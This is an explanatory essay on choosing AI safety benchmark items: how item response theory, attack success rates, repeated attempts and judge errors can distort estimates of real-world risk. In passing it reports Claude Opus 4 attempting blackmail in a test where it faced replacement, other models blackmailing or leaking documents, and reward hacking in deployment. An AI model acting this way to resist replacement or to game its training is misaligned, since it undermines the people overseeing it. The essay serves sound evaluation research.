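# Choosing AI safety test items to separate models or to estimate real-world risk

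## Two aims in choosing safety test items

An AI safety suite is a selected set of prompts or scenarios, called items, that evaluators run on a model to see how it behaves when a user asks for something dangerous or when the situation gives it a chance to misbehave. Developers report the scores when they release a model, and customers, auditors and governments treat them as evidence about whether the model is safe to use.

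Evaluators choose safety test items with two aims. One is to find out whether a model is safer than another model or than its own version from last month. The other is to estimate risk, meaning how often a model will do harm once people are using it and how bad that harm will be. Evaluators often want one suite to serve both aims, but each calls for different items. A question that every model handles well is useless for ranking models, but it may still help estimate risk if it is typical of what users ask.

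### From an item to a score

An *item* is one test prompt or scenario, with a rule for judging the response. A *suite* is the set of items from which evaluators compute a safety score. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical suite, the AILuminate benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons. Software sends each prompt to the model and collects the response. A group of language models adapted by MLCommons then judges whether the response violates a written policy. Under that policy, a response may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The share of responses that violate the policy determines the model's grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. The benchmark tests only single exchanges, so it doesn't cover what happens when a user keeps pushing after a refusal.

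Many evaluators report an *attack success rate* instead, which is the share of harmful goals in a suite for which the judge marked the model's response a failure. If the model fails 20 of a suite's 400 items, the rate is 5%. The rate therefore depends partly on which items were chosen for the suite.

The choice of judge, which scores the models' responses, also affects the results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which gathered responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, lists three kinds of judge: a search for fixed phrases, a trained classifier, and another language model. Language models are now the common choice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 resources for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) and found AI judges in over half of the tools that run tests. None of the tools explicitly provided for human scoring.

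*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a crossed evaluation of five safety benchmarks, which separated the effect of the scoring method from the effect of the prompt set. The scoring method affected the safety estimates more. When two suites disagree about a model, the items are therefore only one possible cause. Item choice can still be a problem, because five suites can agree closely with one another and all leave out the same part of what users do.

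### From a score to a risk

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls a safety score a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Test builders first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's outputs on those prompts to a number. To draw conclusions about the world from that number, one needs to know which real-world quantity it is supposed to match.

One candidate measure of real-world risk is the *deployment rate*, the share of real interactions in which a released model shows a given bad behaviour. OpenAI measures it for some of its models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed calculator hacking, a way of gaming the reward used in training, in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversational turns after release, or about one in 2,800. An attack success rate of 5%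 and a deployment rate of 0.035% can both be correct for the same model and behaviour, because the first is a share of attempts in a test suite and the second is a share of all real interactions.

A deployment rate is still not a risk. Ghosh and colleagues follow the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and then to add up over the kinds of harm:

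risk = (frequency of harm 1 × severity of harm 1) + (frequency of harm 2 × severity of harm 2) + …

Suppose that, per million conversations, a model gives mildly bad advice 100 times, at one unit of harm each, and serious help with a violent crime once, at 1,000 units. The bad advice then contributes 100 units of harm and the help with crime contributes 1,000. There is no agreed scale for these units, which is one reason evaluators seldom write out the sum. But anyone who calls a test suite's score a measure of risk has assumed some frequencies and severities, deliberately or not.

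AILuminate's official prompt set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. A plain average over that set would treat all 12 categories as equally common and equally serious. Ghosh and colleagues write that the list of hazards was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm.

### Four rules for choosing items

A team that wants to rank models with few test items looks for items on which the models' results differ. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used item response theory (IRT) to find the items in six safety benchmarks that reveal most about how models differ. IRT is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each item's properties from the same responses. For their fixed short tests, they first discarded every item whose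 results had a variance across models of 0.01 or less. Most of their benchmarks had about 77 models, and with that many, an item passes the filter if even one model's result differs from the rest. The filter therefore removes the items on which all models behave alike.

They judged the method by how well a short test reproduces the ranking from the full one, and by that measure it works very well. On AIR-Bench 2024, a suite of 5,694 items in 314 risk categories, a version that chooses items separately for each model kept the rank correlation above 0.90 with 99.9% fewer items, or about six per model. Six items cannot cover 314 categories, but ranking models doesn't require covering them all.

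OpenAI keeps a set of evaluations called Challenging Prompts, which Williams and colleagues describe as production prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour. Software engineers similarly keep a test for every bug they have fixed. A failure on one of these prompts shows that a known problem remains. It gives little idea of how many users will encounter the problem, because every prompt was chosen for having induced misbehaviour before.

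These conversations are real, so the example shows that even realistic items can form a collection very different from ordinary use.

Safety test items can be chosen for their effect on an audience. In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and that it attempted blackmail in most runs. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one employee's account, and others at the company may have had other reasons. Choosing items for this purpose means keeping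 the scenarios that people will remember.

The blackmail rate in such a test is conditional on the set-up. To estimate a deployment rate, one would have to multiply it by how often a deployed model is in a situation with a secret, a threat and no third option, which the test does not measure.

Williams and colleagues did the opposite of Challenging Prompts and chose test items to represent real use. They drew user turns uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each turn, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is a direct forecast of the rate of bad replies in deployment. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

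The forecasts in these experiments apply to only some conversations. The team left out enterprise customers, traffic from outside programs that call the model, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A uniform sample can also miss rare events, however grave they are. If a behaviour turns up once in a million turns, a sample of 100,000 turns has about a 90% chance of containing no case of it.

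Many test suites mix these rules or follow none of them strictly. For AILuminate, MLCommons hired three suppliers to write prompts, divided evenly across hazards and across two types of user, one who asks bluntly and one who knows a few simple tricks. Fifteen volunteers then spot-checked prompts for realism. Because the prompts represent a list of hazards, they are more representative than a collection of past failures but less representative than a sample of traffic.

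Whether benchmarks predict harm is a separate question for each way of choosing items, because evidence about one doesn't carry over to the others. If six items reproduce a ranking, that is evidence only about rankings. If Challenging Prompts turn out to forecast deployment rates badly, that is evidence against using collections of past failures to forecast, but it leaves open how well a set chosen for spread would do. One example is a plain request for advice about a medicine that every current model answers safely. Selecting for spread or for past failures would exclude it, and nobody would choose it to show a legislator. A sample of real use would include such requests in proportion to how often people make them.

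### The same problem in educational testing

Teachers and psychologists argued about this in the 1960s. In a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, Robert Glaser distinguished two things a test score can mean. A norm-referenced score ranks a student relative to other students, such as in the top tenth of the class. A criterion-referenced score compares the student's performance with a fixed standard, such as being able to solve quadratic equations, regardless of how the rest of the class does.

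In "Implications of Criterion-Referenced Measurement" (1969), W. J. Popham and T. R. Husek explained why norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests need different items. A norm-referenced test needs scores to vary. An item that everybody passes adds the same point to every score and changes nobody's rank, so the usual statistics flag it for removal. Items on a criterion-referenced test should instead be chosen because they reflect the skill in question, even if everyone passes them, as may happen when the teaching was good. For example, a theory test for drivers should include a question about what a red light means even if no candidate has got it wrong in ten years. Popham and Husek also warned that the standard measures of a test's quality depend on variation, so a sound criterion-referenced test can appear worthless by those measures.

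Glaser also pointed out that the items that best show whether a course worked may be useless for telling apart the students who took it. If the whole class fails an item in September and passes it in June, the item doesn't distinguish between any of the students, but it is excellent evidence that the course worked. A developer who compares a model before and after safety training is likewise evaluating the training.

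Most AI testing is norm-referenced. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) observes that benchmarks are inherently built to compare systems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) applies Glaser's terms directly and argues that norm-referenced testing suits AI worse than it suits people. Norms require a stable population, but there are few leading models, and it is unclear that they form a population at all. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls a population of models a very volatile reference point, given the pace of progress. An item that fails to separate this year's models may separate next year's. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* urges a move to criterion-referenced measures but concedes that writing them first requires a far better understanding of the property being tested.

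The parallel is limited because a criterion-referenced test needs a defined domain but need not weight its parts by how often they come up. A driving test may include one question each on red lights and level crossings, though drivers meet red lights daily and level crossings rarely. An estimate of deployment risk needs both the domain and the weights. AILuminate is close to a criterion-referenced test, while the random sample of ChatGPT turns also accounts for frequency, but not severity.

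### What each rule is good for

None of the four rules is a mistake in itself. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), developers want benchmarks to compare models, track progress, find weaknesses, and give cheap and frequent signals during development. Selecting items for spread works well for comparison, and there seems little reason to run 5,694 items if a handful ranks the models in the same order. It can also help track training, as long as the short test keeps items on which a model might get worse, including some that every model now passes.

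A collection of past failures is the natural place to start when the aim is to find and fix failures, and the transcripts matter more than the failure rate. CSET likewise says that full logs of prompts and responses from red-teaming tools suit debugging, while summary statistics such as the attack success rate suit leaderboards.

The LessWrong post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends striking scenarios. It responded to later Anthropic research in which models from several companies blackmailed executives or leaked documents in invented corporate settings. There is a good case for such tests, because one reproducible instance refutes the claim that a model would never do such a thing, however odd the circumstances.

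Release decisions are the hardest case because they require more than one kind of test. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs representative items to estimate how often ordinary failures will happen. It also needs to know about disasters too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Williams and colleagues, who argue for sampling real traffic, still call traditional stress tests crucial for those.

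Ghosh and colleagues list decisions about deployment readiness among AILuminate's uses, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* notes that people increasingly treat benchmark scores as evidence in deployment, audit and governance. A score meant to rank models, check for old bugs or get a politician's attention can therefore end up as evidence about whether a product is safe to release. Which of these uses does each selection rule support? And can a score still be used to estimate deployment risk if evaluators chose the items to separate models, to retest past failures or to attract attention?

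## Why items that separate models can misstate risk

Evaluators can use item response theory to calculate how much a single item reveals about the difference between models. The same calculation shows what a test suite loses when they keep only the items that reveal the most.

### How much one item reveals

Both of the safety studies that used the theory fitted its two-parameter logistic model. It gives the probability P that a model passes an item, which in a safety suite means that the model responds safely:

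P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's underlying safety, which analysts can't observe directly and must infer from its responses. The item has a difficulty b, on the same scale as θ, and a positive discrimination a. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

When θ equals b, P is 50% whatever the value of a, so difficulty is the level of safety at which a model has an even chance of passing. Spagliardi and colleagues write that even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely to items with a high b. Discrimination controls how fast P changes with θ near b. On an item with b = 0 and a = 2, a model with θ = −1 passes 12% of the time and a model with θ = 1 passes 88% of the time. If a were 0.5, the same models would pass 38% and 62% of the time, and a single response would be much weaker evidence of which model produced it.

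Statisticians put a number on this, called the item's information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of one response. The slope, aP(1 − P), is how fast the pass rate changes with θ, and the variance, P(1 − P), measures the randomness in that response. The division gives a²P(1 − P).

With a = 2, an item that a model passes half the time carries 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information. An item that the model passes 99% or 1% of the time carries 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04 units. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) points out that information always peaks where θ = b, at a²/4.

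Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimate of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five items at 1 unit each give a standard error of 0.2. An evaluator would need about 630 items that the model passes 99% of the time to get the same precision. Informative items therefore let evaluators rank models with a short test.

Hofmann and colleagues built a method that gives a model, at each step, the most informative item for its current estimated ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their method had higher validity and less noise than random sampling while using fifty times fewer items. They measured validity by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. Spagliardi and colleagues, who adapted the method to safety, call this check ill-posed for safety benchmarks because these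 target many kinds of harm rather than a single shared competence. They instead measure agreement with the full benchmark, but this doesn't show how well the full benchmark matches anything outside itself.

An item's information also depends on which model is being tested. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving over 50 training steps and found that very easy items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, carried the most information at the start and very difficult ones did at the end. If evaluators tune a suite to this year's models, they will therefore drop some items that would have been useful for testing weaker models, which a company may well be running.

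### Items on which all models behave alike

If every model fails an item, or every model passes it, its estimated difficulty goes towards plus or minus infinity, so the fitting procedure cannot place it on the scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes removing all such items before fitting because they contain no information about how the models in the group differ.

Items on which every model scores the same don't show differences between models, so a suite designed to separate models leaves them out, whether every model passes or every model fails. Suppose one of these items is an ordinary question about mixing two medicines, and every current model gives an answer that could kill the person asking. This is probably the most important finding in the suite, but the item would be dropped along with those that every model handles perfectly.

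If a test suite drops the items on which all models agree, nobody can tell from the remaining items how many of the dropped ones were failures. Suppose the models agree on 70 of a suite's 100 items, and one model fails 15 of the other 30. Its failure rate on the shortened suite is 50%. On the full suite, its rate was 25% if every model passes 60 of the 70 dropped items and fails 10, but 75% if every model passes 10 and fails 60.

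The share of items on which models agree can be large. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) gave twelve models a 406-item test on Indian financial regulation, which is not a safety test but raises the same issue. All twelve gave the same result on 148 items (36.5%). Pall argues that how far to trust a difference on a leaderboard depends on how many items separate the models rather than on the total. That seems right for leaderboards, but a bank that wants to know how often a model misreads a regulation also needs the 148 items on which the models agreed.

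*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) defines a benchmark's validity by how well its items distinguish among the most capable models of the day. Its formal model also gives each item a governance weight, but an easy item still contributes less to validity as models improve, and an item too difficult for every model doesn't distinguish among them. This definition suits the paper's subject, measuring capability. In safety testing, however, an item that every model fails reveals a harm that choosing a different one among them wouldn't avoid, so a definition of validity that gives the item no value would be a poor guide to risk.

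### How the order can reverse

Selection can remove information about the level of failure, and it can also put models in the wrong order. Consider two invented models, A and B, that receive three kinds of risky requests in deployment. Most are routine, such as a direct question about something dangerous. A few are elaborate jailbreaks, which are prompts carefully written to get around a model's safeguards. The rest are requests that neither model has learned to handle. The table shows the results for a million risky requests.

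| Kind of request | Requests | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800,000 | 2% | 4% | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Elaborate jailbreaks | 10,000 | 60% | 10% | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Hard for both models | 190,000 | 20% | 20% | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| All risky requests | 1,000,000 | 6.0% | 7.1% | 60,000 | 71,000 |

The deployment rates over this traffic are 6.0% for A and 7.1% for B, so A is the safer model. The models differ by 2 percentage points on routine requests, 50 points on jailbreaks and zero on the requests that are hard for both, so an evaluator who wants items that separate them would choose the jailbreaks. Attack success rates on the jailbreaks are 60% for A and 10% for B, so a suite made of them ranks the models in the wrong order and makes A look six times as dangerous as B.

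The shared failures are also missing from the score, although they make up 63% of A's failures and 54% of B's, and so most of the harm from each model if every failure is equally bad. Each model passes these items 80% of the time. Because the chance of passing doesn't rise with θ, the estimated discrimination a is close to zero, and so is the information, even though P(1 − P) is not small.

The jailbreak suite correctly shows that model A fails 60% of elaborate jailbreaks, and a company worried mainly about determined attackers should prefer model B. But it is a mistake to treat the suite's results as estimates of how often the models fail across all risky traffic.

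Differences in severity could also make the suite's order correct. If a failure on a jailbreak does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a failure on a routine request, B carries less risk than A. This is a serious possibility, because people who put effort into a jailbreak may well want something worse than the average user does. But the severities would then justify the order, and an evaluator who picked the items for spread has not looked at them. The risk order also flips if jailbreaks make up more than 3.2% of the traffic and the share of requests that are hard for both models shrinks to make room.

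Even if the suite covered all three kinds of request in equal numbers, the average failure rate would be 27% for A and 11% for B, which is still the wrong order. An evaluator who knew the true share of each kind could correct this by reweighting the results, but reweighting cannot account for a kind of request that the suite leaves out.

The choice of items also affects what developers work on. If A's developer halves the failures on jailbreaks, A's score on the jailbreak suite improves from 60% to 30%, while its failure rate in deployment falls from 6.0% to 5.7%. If the developer instead halves the failures on the requests that are hard for both models, the score doesn't change, but the failure rate in deployment falls to 4.1%. A team that judges its progress by the suite will choose the fix that prevents 3,000 failures per million requests over the one that prevents 19,000.

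### When the order survives

A single θ per model cannot produce the numbers in the example. In the two-parameter model, a is positive for every item, so a model with a higher θ is more likely to pass each item. But model A is safer on routine requests and model B is safer on jailbreaks, so the items must measure at least two traits.

If one underlying trait drives failures of every kind, choosing items that separate models doesn't change the models' safety ranking. Suppose a model with more of the trait is at least as likely to pass each item as a model with less. Then its expected failure rate is no higher on any set of items, however evaluators choose or weight them. Real traffic is one such set, with each request weighted by how often it occurs. The models' expected failure rates must therefore fall in the same order on every test suite and in every deployment, apart from ties.

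Test theorists set three conditions for ranking test-takers by total score: the items must measure a single trait, the chance of passing each item must never fall as the trait rises, and, once the trait is known, the response to one item must carry no further information about the response to another. Under these conditions, according to *Assumptions and properties of two level nonparametric item response theory models*, a test-taker with more of the trait is at least as likely to reach any given total score. This ordering is stochastic, so in a short test luck can still put two close models in the wrong order.

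*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that a single safety ability could not summarise its eight benchmarks. A single ability may still be enough within a narrow area, such as direct requests for help with violence, but that looks much less plausible for a suite that mixes refusals, medical advice and the behaviour of software agents.

*Item discrimination: when more is worse*, an article on educational testing, explains that an item can also discriminate sharply because it is sensitive to a second, unwanted trait that is correlated with the trait of interest. Suppose that safer models also tend to be better at languages, and that a test item makes a harmful request in garbled English. The models that understand the request recognise it as harmful and refuse, while the others respond without fully understanding it and say something unsafe. The item separates the models well, but partly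 because it tests comprehension. If the most discriminating items are treated as the best, the suite will collect items like this and drift towards measuring language skill.

### What selection does to a test's contents

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Item Selection Techniques* (1964), Richard Cox tested this kind of drift on 379 multiple-choice questions from three end-of-term science examinations at Michigan State University. Judges sorted the questions by the skill they required: knowledge, comprehension, application or analysis. Cox then used the results of 1,000 men and 1,000 women to pick the 100 most discriminating questions for each group on each of two standard indices, and compared these short tests with the full pool.

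Comprehension questions made up 29% of the pool but 38% and 40% of the men's short tests, because on average they best separated high scorers from low scorers. Knowledge questions fell from 27% of the pool to between 20% and 24% of each of the four short tests. When Cox repeated the selection with only the highest-scoring men, analysis questions fell from 20% to 10%. He concluded that the short tests would not adequately measure what the full pool measured.

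A random draw of 100 questions from such a pool would typically miss a category's true share by about four percentage points, so the drop in knowledge questions in any one test could be due to chance. The rise in comprehension questions to 40% and the halving of analysis questions are less likely to be. Even these shifts are small compared with the invented example, where selection removes 99% of the traffic.

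The results also depended on who took the test. Application questions made up 24% of the pool, but when one index was used to select questions, they made up 18% of the men's short test and 31% of the women's. Those two tests shared only 67 of their 100 questions. The choice of index mattered less, since within each group the two indices produced short tests that shared about 80 questions. For AI suites, this suggests that the set of models used for calibration may shape a short test more than the choice of statistic does. If those models come from a few developers with similar safety training, a whole category of harm could be dropped from the suite because the models all handle it equally well or equally badly.

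### Why the level can be wrong even when the order is right

Suppose A were also the safer model on jailbreaks, failing 10% of them while B failed 60%. The deployment failure rates would be 5.5% for A and 7.6% for B, so the jailbreak suite would rank the models correctly. But a reader of the suite scores would take B to be six times as dangerous as A, when B fails about 1.4 times as often in deployment. A regulator who applied an 8% limit to those scores would reject both models, although both have deployment failure rates below 8%.

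To read a score as a level, one needs to know how the items relate to the situations they stand for. In *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (1980), Linn wrote that an absolute reading of a school test score depends on a clear definition of the domain and on how well the test represents it. If the definition is complete enough for random sampling, probability theory supports an estimate of the share of the domain that the student would answer correctly. Likewise, a model that fails 5% of 400 items drawn at random from a defined domain probably fails between 3% and 7% of the whole domain.

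Random sampling can be used to estimate real-world risk because each situation has a known inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the suite. If evaluators keep only the items on which models differ, a situation that all models handle alike has an inclusion probability of zero. Evaluators can still calculate an interval around the score, but it applies to a population made up only of items that separate models, and no such population occurs in practice.

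Linn also cautioned that random sampling proves little. The estimate holds only if the student could take all the items under identical conditions, and he noted that "identical conditions" covers a great deal. The estimate doesn't support claims about the student's ability or any particular use of the score. Fully specified domains were also rare and mostly narrow, with arithmetic as the main example. The range of things people will ask a chatbot is much broader and harder to specify, so even evaluators who want a representative suite have to settle for a sample of past traffic or a list of categories.

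### What an attack success rate estimates

In statistics, the *estimand* is the real-world quantity that a score should estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used this idea in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to work out when two attack success rates can be compared.

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe what happened in the trial. Anyone who calls the new treatment superior is also claiming that it will work better for future patients and that survival is the right outcome to measure. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other, however many patients took part. The researchers argue that mismatched comparisons like this are common in AI red-teaming.

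An attack success rate, in their framework, estimates a probability with three ingredients:

- a *goal distribution*, which fixes how likely each harmful request is to come up;
- a *success criterion*, which settles whether a given response to a given request counts as a failure;
- the *conditions* of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker has.

In the simplest case, with one attempt and no attempt to disguise the request, the estimand is

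α = Pr[s(L(p), p) = 1], with the request p drawn from the goal distribution.

L(p) is the model's response to p, and s is the success criterion, equal to 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. An actual test replaces the goal distribution with a finite set of prompts and s with a judge.

Two rates support a claim about which model is safer if they meet two conditions. Their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate, must be comparable, meaning that a comparison of the true values would bear on the claim. The rates must also be valid measurements of those estimands. Definitions must be sensible as well as exact. Defining a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would be exact, but it would be useless for measuring harm. Larger samples and confidence intervals can't fix a failure to meet either condition, because they address only random sampling error.

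In the example of A and B, the jailbreak suite and the deployment rate share a success criterion but have different goal distributions. The goal distribution also causes problems within a single suite. Evaluators often report that a model is weaker against one category of harm than another, for instance adult content against hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts across categories, so one category's prompts may be a much harder test than the other's. They say the comparison clearly makes sense in one case, when the prompts in each category follow the distribution of harmful prompts in actual use. The difference then shows which kind of harmful request the system complies with more often in typical use, but not that the system is more vulnerable to that kind of harm in an absolute sense.

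### One attempt or 392

Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts to allow for each goal. An attack success rate is the share of goals for which an attack succeeds, so a tester who makes more attempts per goal gets a higher rate from the same model.

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack succeeded on 89% of goals against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an earlier attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the two figures were produced. With the new attack, the testers collected 392 responses for each goal, 8 under each of 49 model settings, and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. With the earlier attack, they collected one response per goal. If a goal has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't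 show that the new attack is better.

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, the Microsoft group ran the experiment again with the same 100 prompts. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. On the 13B model the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, changing only at the highest levels of randomness. The rate for at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the responses more random. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate also rose noticeably.)

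The average success rate can stay the same while the best-of-49 rate rises, because the average doesn't show how success is spread across prompts. If two of ten prompts always succeed and the other eight never do, the success rate is 20% with either one attempt or 49. If each of the ten instead succeeds 20% of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but nearly every prompt succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. More randomness moved Llama 2 from something like the first pattern towards the second. The chance of success fell for many prompts, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero.

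Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the undisguised prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chu and colleagues had allowed about 50 attempts for each of 17 attack methods but only one for the undisguised prompts, which had a reported success rate of 31%. With 50 attempts at a high level of randomness, the undisguised prompts reached 83%. In the original study, the best attack reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent power may have come from repetition.

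The right way to count attempts depends on the purpose. A worried parent who asks a chatbot one question is close to the single-attempt case, while someone who uses a script to try many prompts is closer to the 392-attempt case. Estimating a deployment rate requires knowing how many attempts real users make, and for which goals. Converting a best-of-392 rate to a single-attempt rate also requires the success chance of each prompt, which published results seldom include.

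### Prompts that are not harmful and judges that err

Even when estimands are comparable, the items may fail to measure what they should. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation in the usage policies of large AI companies. Without disguise, the prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in a few categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or the prompts were flawed.

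Chouldechova and colleagues found many prompts that a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policy, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They then compared each of the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would have been a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and clearly not a violation for two. Several asked only whether the model *could* produce campaign material. Chu and colleagues had highlighted the political category as having the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%.

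A model that complied with all ten prompts would have an attack success rate of 100% under the original scoring, 80% if only the clear and borderline prompts count, and 10% if only the clear one counts. The labels are one group's judgment of ten prompts, and others might classify some of them differently. But they would have to disagree a great deal to restore the original conclusion.

Choosing items for spread does not protect a suite against harmless questions labeled as harmful, such as one about dating apps. It does remove some bad items. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination items in capability benchmarks had the wrong answer marked as correct. But a harmless question labeled as harmful may separate models very well, because cautious models refuse it and helpful models answer it. Selection for spread would then keep the question, and models would score better for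 refusing it.

The judge adds errors of its own. If it flags a share t of the truly harmful responses and, by mistake, a share f of the harmless ones, the expected attack success rate is

t × α + f × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from one model, and 90% and 30% from the other. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough. The judge has to make the same kinds of error on both models.

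Real judges can reverse an order in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used two judges to score one attack on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False alarms matter most when true failures are rare, as they usually are in deployment. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 requests, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of the safe responses. The measured failure rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. In a suite of hard items with a true failure rate near 50%, the same judge's measurement would be off by less than five percentage points, and few people would notice the error.

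## What item response studies of safety benchmarks found

In 2026, two research groups fitted item response models to real safety benchmarks, and both asked how few items an evaluator needs. Spagliardi and colleagues published their study in June. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, followed in August. It covers more models and also examines what the benchmarks have in common.

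Both groups borrowed their methods from capability testing. In tinyBenchmarks (2024), Maia Polo and colleagues used an item response model to choose a small set of questions to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark. Kipnis and colleagues took a similar approach in metabench (2025), and both projects cut leaderboards to between 1% and 3% of their items. Both tests give every model the same questions. Hofmann and colleagues instead adapted the questions to each model, as educational testers have done with people since at least the 1980s. They found that a model's scores fluctuated more during training on tinyBenchmarks than on the same number of random items, and much less on the adaptive test than on random items.

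Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models, ranging from open models with a billion parameters to commercial ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. They collected one response per item from each model and scored it with the judge that each benchmark's makers prescribe.

Spagliardi and colleagues studied six benchmarks. For four, they took results for 77 or 82 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. For the other two, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP, they tested 29 models themselves on multiple-choice questions. The WMDP questions probe knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe. A model that knows little biology therefore gets a high "safety ability" on that benchmark.

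### What the benchmarks have in common

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that would account for the correlations between benchmarks. They used the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows how the benchmarks fell into groups and what kind of judge scored each group.

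| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model; trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for fixed phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are both sets of harmful requests, and models' abilities on them had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, which models should answer. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests thus tend to refuse more of the harmless ones too. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

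Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet those five fell into three different groups. Selecting a subset of items does not change how models rank if every item measures the same trait, but the items in these eight benchmarks clearly measure more than one.

Averages of safety benchmarks can mislead when a high score means strictness on some benchmarks and leniency on others. Using 25 adaptively chosen items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could recover the models' ranking on a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on all three meant strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing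 items gave. The researchers point out that estimating an incoherent average more efficiently does not make it coherent. However, the reversed three-benchmark average measures strictness rather than safety, so a model that refused every request would rank first.

The opposition between refusing and over-refusing appears to be robust. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found it in a separate collection of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Of all the pairs of concepts they compared, refusal and over-refusal most needed two separate traits to predict responses on both benchmarks together.

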